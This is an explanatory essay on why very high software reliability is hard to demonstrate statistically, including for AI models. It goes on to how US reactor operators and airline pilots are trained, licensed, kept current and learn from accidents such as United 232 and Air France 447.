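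Littlewood and Strigini admitted that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since people who buy safety-critical software usually know something about how its developers work. They therefore calculated how confident an observer would need to be before testing. In one example, the program must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The observer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46 per cent, so passing the test raises it by only four percentage points.

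A developer's track record could justify some of that belief, but less than one might expect. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing, even if the new project resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof can also help, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

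Airliner software may be reliable enough, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could know this until it had been in service for a very long time. If the earlier example fleet flew all its 450 million hours without a software failure, that record would support a claim of about seven failures per billion hours, but by then the aircraft would be at the end of their service lives.

They advised designing plants so that no single program has to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance that barred safety analyses from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can also check whether software meets that level.

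### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers often want to reuse software with a long service record, even if its developers did not follow a safety standard. They argue that it is "proven in use". IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts statistical arguments of this kind, while DO-178C does not let manufacturers assign software a failure rate.

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) think DO-178C is right because the arithmetic depends on conditions that software rarely meets. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the arithmetic but insist on much the same conditions. The software must be the same version that produced the record, it must run in the same operating domain, and the record must include every failure.

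Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of operating hours after any change to the software, unless the developer can explain why the old data still apply. This includes bug fixes, which can introduce worse bugs.

**The same operating domain.** Ladkin and Littlewood require the new mix of inputs to be identical to the old one, because a single new input can cause trouble. For example, some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old plant but sometimes occurs in the new one, the old record is misleading. Differences can also be hard to spot. The developer of one program assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

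The length of each run matters as well as the total hours. A million copies that each run for an hour accumulate a million hours, but they provide no evidence about the second hour. In 2015, the FAA warned about a fault in the Boeing 787 that no number of runs shorter than 248 days would have exposed. After 248 days of continuous power, the software counters in the aircraft's generator control units would all overflow at the same time, and it could lose all AC electrical power.

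Operating hours are useful evidence only if people notice each failure, recognise it and record it in enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied monitors that decide whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving. Some logs record that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened when there was none. Assessors who tried to use these logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions are also hard to judge, because if the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their model.

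### What an update or a new use does to the record

All three conditions are hard to meet with AI products. Retraining a model can change its response to any input, including inputs it previously handled well, so the retrained model is a new version. If the supplier hosts the model, it may change without any action by plant staff.

Frequent updates therefore limit what a service record can prove. Suppose all 94 American reactors ran the same model nonstop, reported no failures and received an update every three months. Each update would restart the count, so each version would accumulate about 206,000 hours. That is enough to claim a failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000 hours, which is 15,000 times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

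A new use changes the operating domain even if the model stays the same. An assistant's years of success at finding the right documents would be almost no evidence that it can recommend valve settings. The domain can also change without a formal decision, as staff learn what a general-purpose model can do and start asking it different questions.

Many AI errors go unreported because they leave no trace. An engineer who notices a wrong answer may ignore it, and the exchange is then logged as a success. If the engineer believes the answer, the error may go undiscovered for months.

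The mathematics also assumes that past inputs do not affect later failures. Ladkin and Littlewood note that many reactor protection systems meet this assumption because they return to a known starting state after each demand. The assumption fails for an AI assistant that carries a long conversation or stored notes from one task to the next.

### Combining prior evidence with operating hours

Engineers usually know more about a system than how many hours it has run, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without exaggerating it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

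For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent sure that a protection system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and have no firm view beyond that. The claim to establish is that it fails less than once in 10,000. The worst case puts 90 per cent of the belief at exactly one in 100,000 and the rest just above one in 10,000. After n demands without failure, the odds that the claim is true are

9 × e^(0.00009n) to 1

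The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 8,300 demands instead of 30,000. This saving is useful but depends on the assessor's initial belief that the system was probably ten times better than it had to be. To apply the same reasoning to aviation's limit, an assessor would have to start out 90 per cent sure that the failure rate was below one in 10 billion hours, and the system would still need 830 million hours of flying.

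*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, further successes can lower the assessor's conservative confidence. The assessor cannot rule out that the program is unreliable and that its long run of successes is just a streak.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also uses the method to apply evidence to a new operating domain. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. A hypothetical assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, partly because difficult situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. In this case, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter provide as much evidence as about 120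 in summer. More winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter is a fair guide to summer.

The vehicle's software did not change in that calculation, and the researchers leave combined changes of software and surroundings to future work. Earlier studies handled software changes by assuming the new version was probably an improvement. For a retrained model, the assessor most needs to check that assumption.

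Salako and Muhammad also describe proposals for staged deployment, in which a few vehicles operate first and the fleet grows as evidence accumulates. This exposes fewer people to risk while confidence is low, although it does not make the evidence arrive faster.

### Diverse channels

Another way to reach a demanding target is to combine systems that each meet a modest one. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in 100 million.

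Separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never share a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

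Diversity still helps. Daniels and Tudor cite a reanalysis of the same experiment, which estimated that three versions voting together would be five to nine times more reliable than one. That improvement is useful where failure has serious consequences, but it is far smaller than the factor of thousands expected if the versions failed independently. All the versions also worked from the same requirements, so voting could not have protected against a mistake in those requirements.

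Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a better argument for a pair of unequal channels. One channel is complex and has a measured failure rate, while the other is so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple one has any fault, the pair should fail no more than about once in a million demands. The assessor can multiply the two probabilities because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever input arrives, but must still avoid basing both figures on the same doubtful assumption. An AI controller could serve as the complex channel but not the simple one.

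### Certifying a neural network by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying neural networks by their estimated failure rate, because nobody can inspect them like ordinary code. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the network must handle. The developer then tests the network by sampling, without needing to see inside it.

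Their example is a network that recognises pedestrians for a car's automatic brakes. The tester takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it, adding effects such as glare, lens scratches and electronic noise. For each variation, the tester records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score highest. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

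The method has done well where researchers could check it. On small networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, its estimates came within 1 per cent of an exact count and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. With language models and random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, which the formal guarantee requires. The estimates in one such case were still accurate.

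Levy and Perl set the braking system's limit at one failure in a billion operating hours, and present the case as a proof of concept without a measured result. Their formula for the sampling margin, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how hard it would be to obtain one. Even if the limit applied to each photograph, a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence would take

ln 100 / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs

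At a million photographs a second, this testing would take about 73,000 years. A limit of one in a thousand would require about 2.3 million photographs, which is practical.

The bell curve does not remove the difficulty, because a modest sample can show only that the middle of the curve fits. A one-in-a-billion failure lies far out in the tail, where there are no samples to compare with the curve. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to models that researchers had checked only at ordinary levels of reliability.

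The certificate also covers less than a driver might assume. The test starts from photographs that the network already classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians whom the network misses in a clear picture. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range, and they warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The method's main advantage over a service record is that developers can repeat it quickly after every update.

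### What a simulator leaves out

Simulation is the usual way to make up for a shortage of operating hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the simulator and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each response was correct. No person can check a billion responses, so the oracle is usually another program, which may have faults of its own.

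A simulator also contains only the conditions that its builders included. The controller's real failure rate has two parts:

failures in simulated conditions + (how often omitted conditions arise × the chance of failing in them)

Suppose a simulator's builders left out a sensor fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours and always makes the controller fail. A billion simulated hours might pass without a failure, even though the real failure rate would be at least one in 100,000 hours. Another billion simulated hours would reduce uncertainty only about the failure rate under the conditions the simulator includes.

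Boeing's simulator test of an unwanted MCAS activation left out the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. Repeating the test with a thousand more pilots would have measured their response to the activation more precisely, but it still would not have shown how they respond when those other effects occur at the same time.

Engineers try to avoid such gaps by defining the operating domain carefully. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* why these definitions are often incomplete. It may be easy to list the range of each condition, such as speed or altitude, but almost impossible to work out in advance how they all interact, especially when weather is involved. They propose building the definition from recorded data instead. A monitor could then warn when conditions were unfamiliar, but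 the recordings would not show how the controller would behave in them.

Simulation is a good way to find failures in conditions that engineers know about, including ones too dangerous to create in a real plant. Real operation also includes conditions nobody thought of, but engineers can't control when they occur. If an event happens on average once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours of operation to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

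## How reactor operators and pilots are examined and kept current

A reactor operator who works full time for 40 years spends about 80,000 hours on the job. By the 3/r rule, even a whole career without a serious mistake would show only that the operator makes them less often than once in about 27,000 hours, and that evidence would not be complete until retirement. Regulators therefore license people based on their training and examination results, and require them to keep practising and passing tests for as long as they work.

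### Training a reactor operator

In the United States, Part 55 of the federal nuclear regulations contains the rules for operator licences. The plant's owner, not the candidate, must request the examination from the NRC and certify that the candidate has completed the owner's training.

The industry's National Academy for Nuclear Training sets the entry standards. A reactor operator generally needs a high-school diploma and some years of power-plant work. Those who want to start as senior operators, supervising the others, usually need a degree. Since 2022, plants have had more freedom to accept degrees outside engineering. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) found that all 15 applicants who used this route in two years passed, including graduates in nursing and automotive technology.

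Plants design their courses using the systems approach to training. Instructors break the job into tasks, such as isolating a steam generator with a burst tube, and list what a trainee must be able to do for each one. They teach and test those abilities, then revise the course if its graduates do the job badly. A class typically takes about 18 months. Each trainee must also make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or in a simulator.

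Trainees also work alongside a crew as an extra person on shift. NRC guidance used to require at least three months of this, but most plants can now decide how much time their trainees need. One plant cut the time to six weeks. The NRC's reviewers said they would need to see more of the plant's records to conclude that it had based the cut on the systems approach.

### The licensing examination

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) describes the written exam, walk-through and simulator test that applicants must pass.

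The written exam has 75 multiple-choice questions, a six-hour limit and a pass mark of 80 per cent. Applicants for a senior licence answer 25 more questions and need at least 70 per cent on those, as well as 80 per cent overall.

In the walk-through, an examiner sets 15 short tasks, mostly in the control room or simulator and the rest in the plant. Applicants may look up procedures, but they must know the first actions in an emergency by heart. They must also work alone. Operators often ask a colleague to check an action before they take it. An applicant may ask the examiner to do this, but the examiner will only acknowledge the proposed action, whether or not it is right.

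Applicants take the simulator test as members of a crew, in two or three scenarios lasting 1 to 1.5 hours each. Each scenario includes "critical tasks" that the crew must do to keep the plant safe, and the examiners agree beforehand on what counts as failure. The NRC gives an example of a badly written task, which requires the crew to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met that standard, so the examiners need to set a lower limit too. If an applicant starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the mistake still counts against the applicant.

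Anyone who knows what is in an examination is not allowed to teach the people who are about to take it. Examiners can test only a small sample of the job, and they can fairly judge from it how applicants would do on the rest only if applicants could not prepare specifically for that sample.

### What a 97 per cent pass rate means

Between April 2022 and June 2024, 97.1 per cent of applicants passed, according to the NRC. The pass rate was 97.5 per cent for the written paper and 99.7 per cent for the operating test, which combines the walk-through and the simulator.

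Much of the selection happens earlier, because plants give trainees a screening examination near the end of the course and need not put forward anyone who does badly. Even so, a test that only three in a thousand people fail reveals little about how candidates differ and mostly confirms the plant's judgement that they are ready.

Parts of the operating test have also been too easy to pass. NRC staff audited 14 of these tests and found two critical tasks that nobody could have failed. The crew had to do one of them before completing a certain step of the emergency procedure, but the scenario didn't let them complete that step without doing the task. For the other, failure depended on an instability that the simulator might not have been able to reproduce. Three of the 14 tests also included time limits with no obvious basis.

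An applicant can score well on the written exam despite gaps in their knowledge. Until 2021, the NRC gave applicants a separate exam on fundamentals, such as reactor physics and how valves and pumps work. It now includes at least six questions on reactor physics and heat in the main exam. If there were only six, an applicant who got them all wrong and everything else right would score 92 per cent.

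Applicants averaged 87.5 per cent on the fundamentals questions during the first 18 months, although 23 out of 625 got half or fewer right. Those who had taken the old examination did not do significantly better than those who had not. After a formal dissent within the agency, the NRC also trained its inspectors to look for weak fundamentals among working operators.

### Staying current

A licence holder who stops practising loses the right to take the controls well before the licence expires. The table compares the rules for US reactor operators and US airline captains.

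| | Reactor operator | Airline captain |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter | Three take-offs and landings every 90 days |
| After a lapse | 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant | Three supervised take-offs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure |
| Practical test | Every year | Every year, with simulator training or a second test in between |
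| Written examination | At least every two years | No repeat of the licence examination |
| Medical examination | Every two years | Every year, or every six months from the age of 40 |
| Licence expires | After six years | Never |

The plant normally runs the reactor operator's repeat tests itself, and NRC inspectors check how well it does so. If the NRC runs them, the operator completes five walk-through tasks, two simulator scenarios of about an hour each, and a three-hour written exam. The plant must also send the NRC a medical form with each licence application and each six-yearly renewal, and whenever a licence holder develops a disability, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Medical Exam Form for Nuclear Workers*.

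These rules may soon change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) announced a revision of Part 55 as part of a wider rule on licensing, decommissioning and oversight. The Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) listed 5 June as the planned release date. In September the commission proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight for existing plants and new applicants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The proposal is not binding until the commission adopts it, and the table shows the requirements that applied before the overhaul.

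### Licensing an airline pilot

Airline pilots in the United States generally need 1,500 hours of flying to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved university aviation courses with 1,000. Candidates take a course that includes 10 hours in a simulator, pass a written test with at least 70 per cent, and then pass a practical test.

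Pilots also need a type rating for each kind of airliner they fly. To earn one, they spend several weeks studying the aircraft's systems and practising in a simulator, then take a test. A newly rated pilot then flies passengers under a senior pilot's supervision, usually for about 25 hours in a jet.

Congress ordered the 1,500-flight-hour minimum for US airline pilots after a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people. Both pilots already had well over 1,500 hours, but total hours do not show what a pilot practised. European airlines hire copilots with about 200 hours, straight from courses designed for airline flying, and have a broadly similar safety record.

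### From fixed manoeuvres to competencies

Airlines traditionally built their recurrent tests around a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as handling an engine failure on take-off, flying an approach on one engine and abandoning a landing. Repetition makes a pilot's response to these dangerous situations fast and reliable, but it also means that pilots know in advance what they will be tested on.

In a 2013 study, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and much alike when the events were presented as they had been in training. When the same kinds of event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more, a difference that a routine test would have missed.

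Competency-based training focuses on abilities that pilots need in many different situations. EASA lists nine, including manual flying, decision-making and communication. Instructors grade these abilities by watching what pilots do, for example whether a captain asks for the copilot's view before choosing where to divert.

Evidence-based training uses accident reports, flight recordings and training results to decide what pilots should practise. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, published a manual for it in 2013, and EASA now lets airlines use it in place of the traditional recurrent tests. Pilots start with a realistic flight that includes problems they haven't been told about, while an instructor assesses them. They then practise the manoeuvres that depend most on handling skill, and spend the remaining time on scenarios that work on their weaker competencies.

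The older method is easier to grade consistently. Examiners can readily see whether a pilot held altitude to within 100 feet, but they may disagree about whether the pilot made good decisions, so airlines using the newer method have to train their instructors to grade alike. Accidents are also too rare to show whether pilots trained in the new way have fewer of them.

### When the simulator is wrong

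Regulators treat training simulators as equipment that needs its own approval. A reactor simulator usually copies the control room of one plant, down to the position of the switches. The American standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, also covers how the simulated plant behaves. In an accident scenario, the simulator must produce the same alarms and automatic actions as the real plant would, and no others. Owners have to test for differences and correct them.

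In April 2026 the NRC published a draft guide endorsing the 2018 edition of the standard in place of the 2009 edition. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026) explains that the guide covers simulators used for operating tests, requalification and the control changes that trainees must make. Plants generally would not have to follow the guide, but their simulators must still be realistic enough for those uses.

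The FAA grades aircraft simulators from A to D by how closely they match the aircraft. In a level D simulator, the most realistic kind, an experienced pilot can complete a type rating without flying the aircraft. The pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may have passengers aboard, so a habit learned from an error in the simulator can carry over to a passenger flight.

American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. After the Airbus A300 flew into the wake of a larger aircraft, the first officer pushed the rudder hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off. American Airlines had taught its pilots to recover from upsets with a simulator exercise in which a wake rolled the aircraft violently. The simulator briefly weakened the effect of the controls so that the roll would develop. The National Transportation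 Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that this exercise could have led the first officer to overestimate how strongly a wake affects an aircraft and how forcefully to respond. It also blamed the A300's sensitive rudder controls.

The Boeing 737 MAX simulators had a fault too. If pilots switch off the stabiliser motor, they have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which can take great force at high speed. After the two crashes, Boeing found that the simulators did not reproduce this force correctly and changed their software. More practice in a simulator with a fault like this does not help, because it makes pilots more used to the wrong response.

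Simulators will matter even more at new reactors, where operators may do very little by hand. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both psychologists at the NRC, point out that operators have traditionally also relied on cues such as vibration and sound. At advanced plants, they will depend entirely on the displays. Morrow and Hughes Green consider realistic simulation essential for keeping operators ready for rare emergencies.

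### Qualification, competence, proficiency and authority

A person is qualified if they have met the formal requirements for a job, and competent if they can do it well, including in situations their training did not cover. Proficiency means being able to do the job to the required standard now, which takes recent practice. Authority is permission to act. A licence is a reasonable sign of all four, but a person can have some without the others.

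On 4 February 2015, TransAsia Flight 235 lost power in one engine just after take-off from Taipei. The captain shut down the other engine, which was working. He realised his mistake seconds before the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into a river, killing 43 people. He was qualified, met the recent-practice rules and had authority over the aircraft, but he could not handle this emergency.

His training records contained warnings. He had failed a simulator check for promotion to captain the year before and passed on a second attempt. Instructors had since noted that he hesitated over what to do if an engine failed during take-off. The airline had this information, but the only formal result was a pass.

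Competent people can also lack the authority to act. A senior operator who has spent six months teaching in the plant's training department may know the reactor better than anyone on shift, but still has to work 40 supervised hours before taking the controls. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public. The eCFR text of Part 53 requires a senior operator or, at some plants, a generally licensed operator to approve the departure first. An ordinary operator cannot authorise it, even if they see what to do sooner.

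### How well examinations predict performance

There is little direct evidence that people who do better in licensing examinations handle real emergencies better. In its two-year review, the NRC checked whether examiners applied the standards consistently and whether pass rates changed, but it did not compare operators' scores with their later performance on the job. Such a comparison would be difficult because almost everyone passes, serious events are rare, and a whole crew responds to each one.

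The review does describe one relevant event, from December 2022, when licensed operators starting up a reactor withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast power may rise. They had not watched enough different instruments. The NRC linked the event to basic knowledge of reactor physics, although these operators had qualified under the earlier standards, which required the separate examination on fundamentals.

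NRC inspectors recorded 1,169 findings at American reactors from 2021 to 2023 and attributed 19 of them to training. NRC staff traced none of those 19 to weak fundamentals. This is mildly reassuring, but the count depends on how inspectors classify causes. The start-up error evidently was not among the 19, even though the NRC connected it with reactor physics.

Simulator research shows how much performance can vary among licensed operators, which a list of those who passed would not reveal. In an international study at Norway's Halden laboratory, 14 crews of licensed operators had to find and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube. In the simple version, all but one crew finished within the researchers' time limit. In a harder version, where the usual radiation readings were missing, about half took too long.

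Some accidents suggest that failed tests do indicate risk. The Colgan captain, like the TransAsia captain, had failed several flight tests before passing them, and he responded to the stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it. But investigators looked at these records because the aircraft had crashed. Many pilots fail a test and then fly safely for decades, and without counting those pilots, nobody can tell how strongly a failed test predicts an accident.

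Licensing examinations are better supported as checks of minimum knowledge than as predictions of how well someone will do the job. Their questions and tasks come from an analysis of the job, so an applicant who fails has shown a weakness that matters at work. A pass is harder to interpret because doing the job well also depends on qualities the examination does not test.

### What examiners take for granted

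Seventy-five questions and a few hours in a simulator cover very little of what can happen in a reactor. Examiners assume that someone who handles this sample well will also cope with much of the rest. That is usually reasonable with people, because they bring years of everyday experience to the job. Examiners don't ask candidates whether a wet floor might mean a leak, or whether a gauge that has not moved all day might be stuck, because they can expect people to know this already.

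Examiners also assume that candidates will behave on an ordinary night shift much as they did during the test, and that they will have changed little a year later. Because regulators do not fully rely on this assumption, American nuclear workers go through background checks, psychological assessments and random drug tests, and their supervisors watch for unusual behaviour. In June 2026 the NRC proposed revising its fitness-for-duty rules, which cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the changes aim to cut some administrative burdens and match the requirements more closely to the radiological risk.

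Pilots are on board the aircraft they fly, so their own lives depend on landing it safely. In March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He had passed his professional tests, held a valid medical certificate, and hidden his mental illness from the airline. European regulators then required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start work and to provide support programmes that pilots can use without fear of losing their jobs. Some designers of new reactors want operators to work from another site, where they would not share the danger.

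Control rooms and cockpits have more than one person in them partly so that one can catch another's mistake. This works because people differ in their experience and notice different things, unlike identical copies of a program. Shared training makes people more alike, and so more likely to make the same mistakes. After the TransAsia crash, Taiwan's aviation authority tested the airline's other pilots of the same aircraft type on engine failures, and ten of them failed.

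Examiners can also spread errors. At one American plant, a licensing question from a national bank asked what the control room would show if a temperature sensor's circuit broke. The bank's answer was wrong for that plant, which used a more complex circuit. Morrow and Hughes Green expect that reactor vendors may centralise training for some new plants, in which case a mistake in a course could reach the operators of every reactor the vendor sells.

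## How operators gain skill from incidents and lose it under automation

A training course can pass on only what somebody has put into words, and experienced people often know more than that. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. They could not say how they knew when researchers asked, so the researchers took them back through particular cases and drew out a list of signs. Some of these signs were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The list became a training programme for new nurses.

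Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who get things right, while Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied people, experts included, whose confident judgements were wrong. They set out to argue about expert intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they agreed on most of it, including when experience produces real skill and when it produces only confidence.

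### How experts decide without comparing options

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list their options and weigh them up. The researchers expected the commanders to compare just two. In fact, the commanders usually thought of only one, in a process that Klein called a recognition-primed decision:

1. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible action comes to mind.
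2. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular building.
3. If it seems likely to work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, and only if that fails moves on to the next idea.

A reactor operator who sees radiation rising in one steam line can work in the same way. The operator suspects a burst tube in that line's steam generator, imagines isolating the generator, and checks that nothing else on the panel contradicts the diagnosis.

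The method is fast because it stops at the first workable option, but it depends on remembering many situations. Chess masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. The method also depends on the right cue. In the Halden simulator study, many more crews were slow to isolate a burst tube when the usual radiation readings were missing.

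### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition deserves trust only when the surroundings are regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. An experienced fire commander's unease is worth acting on because burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse. Even decades of trading don't make a trader's intuition about a share price trustworthy, because the price gives almost no warning of what it will do next.

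Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because baseless intuitions feel much the same. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he infected them himself.

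Experts are also better at some tasks in their field than others. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and a fire commander with years of experience in house fires may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper. Klein stresses that good experts notice when a case does not fit anything they know, while Kahneman is more struck by how often professionals fail to notice.

Reactors and aircraft meet the first condition well, since they obey physics and carry hundreds of instruments. Serious accidents fail the second because they are so rare that almost all operators retire without finding out whether their instincts about one were right. At the NRC's benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, an operator who spends 80,000 hours on shift has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being present for one.

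Less serious events happen more often. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports on 13 pilots who had lost their sense of which way was up. They described three ways of learning to anticipate it: formal training, briefings and debriefings, and real episodes. Formal training took place every few years and real episodes typically every few days to months, while the frequency of briefings and debriefings depended on the job. Eleven of the 13 thought that training helped them recognise an episode while it was happening. These are pilots' own impressions, but the difference in frequency shows how much of their practice came from ordinary flying.

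### Debriefs, replays and near misses

Training departments try to supply the missing feedback in other ways. The cheapest is the debrief, in which a crew reviews what it saw, what it thought was happening and what it did. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples in 2013 and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. Klein's "premortem" applies the same method to events that have not happened. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why.

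Instructors can also rebuild a real accident in a simulator, so that dozens of crews can practise responding to an event that happened once. Each crew learns within minutes whether its response worked. But the crew often knows how the accident ended, and the simulator reproduces only what the investigators found out.

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so industries collect reports of them. But they can mislead, because a safe outcome hides weaknesses in the checklists, the training or the crew's teamwork. Most in-flight emergencies end in a safe landing even when one of these fell short.

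Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. Participants, some of them from NASA, judged a manager who had made questionable decisions about an unmanned spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version and failed in another. In the third, a serious fault did no harm only because the spacecraft happened to be at a favourable angle to the sun. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, although the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one whose mission failed.

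In a second task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone had the same figures for the chance of failure, but those who knew that earlier drives through similar storms had ended well felt the risk was smaller and were more willing to go. A control-room crew that has restarted an unreliable pump five times without trouble may gain the same false confidence, unless somebody in the debrief asks how close the pump came to failing.

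### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet over Iowa. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and the debris cut the lines of all three, so the control columns no longer worked. The crew had no procedure for this, and neither did the airline's maintenance staff when the crew radioed them, because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible.

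The aircraft began rolling to the right. The captain, Al Haynes, cut the power on the left engine and raised it on the right, and the wings slowly came back towards level. The two remaining engines hung below the wings, so more power also raised the nose and less power lowered it. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor, came forward from the cabin and took over the throttles while the others flew, talked to people on the ground and ran checklists.

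For most of the next 44 minutes, Fitch learned to steer with thrust. The nose rose and fell in long, slow waves, and he had to change the power well before he wanted the effect. The crew reached the runway at Sioux City, but the aircraft was flying at about 215 knots and descending at more than 1,600 feet a minute. A wing tip struck the ground and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

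The NTSB later had other DC-10 pilots try the same manoeuvre in a simulator. They could keep the aircraft flying, but whether it reached the runway in a fit state to land was largely a matter of chance. The NTSB concluded that airlines could not usefully train pilots for it, and that the crew's performance had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

No course had covered this failure, but the crew all knew from years of flying how an aircraft responds to uneven thrust. They could also see the effect of each throttle change and had time to respond to it. According to later accounts, Fitch had experimented in a simulator with flying on throttles alone, after a Japanese Boeing 747 lost its hydraulics and crashed in 1985. Haynes gave much of the credit to United's training in crew resource management, which teaches captains to ask for help and junior crew members to speak up.

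### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic. The crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall. The captain was on his rest break, and two copilots were at the controls. The aircraft was level at 35,000 feet and would have stayed near that altitude if they had held the usual nose angle and engine power.

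The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, while a recorded voice called "stall" continuously for 54 seconds. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first fault, killing all 228 people aboard.

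France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that neither copilot had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. It concluded that surprise played a large part in the first control movements, which were excessive. The crew never said aloud that the aircraft had stalled.

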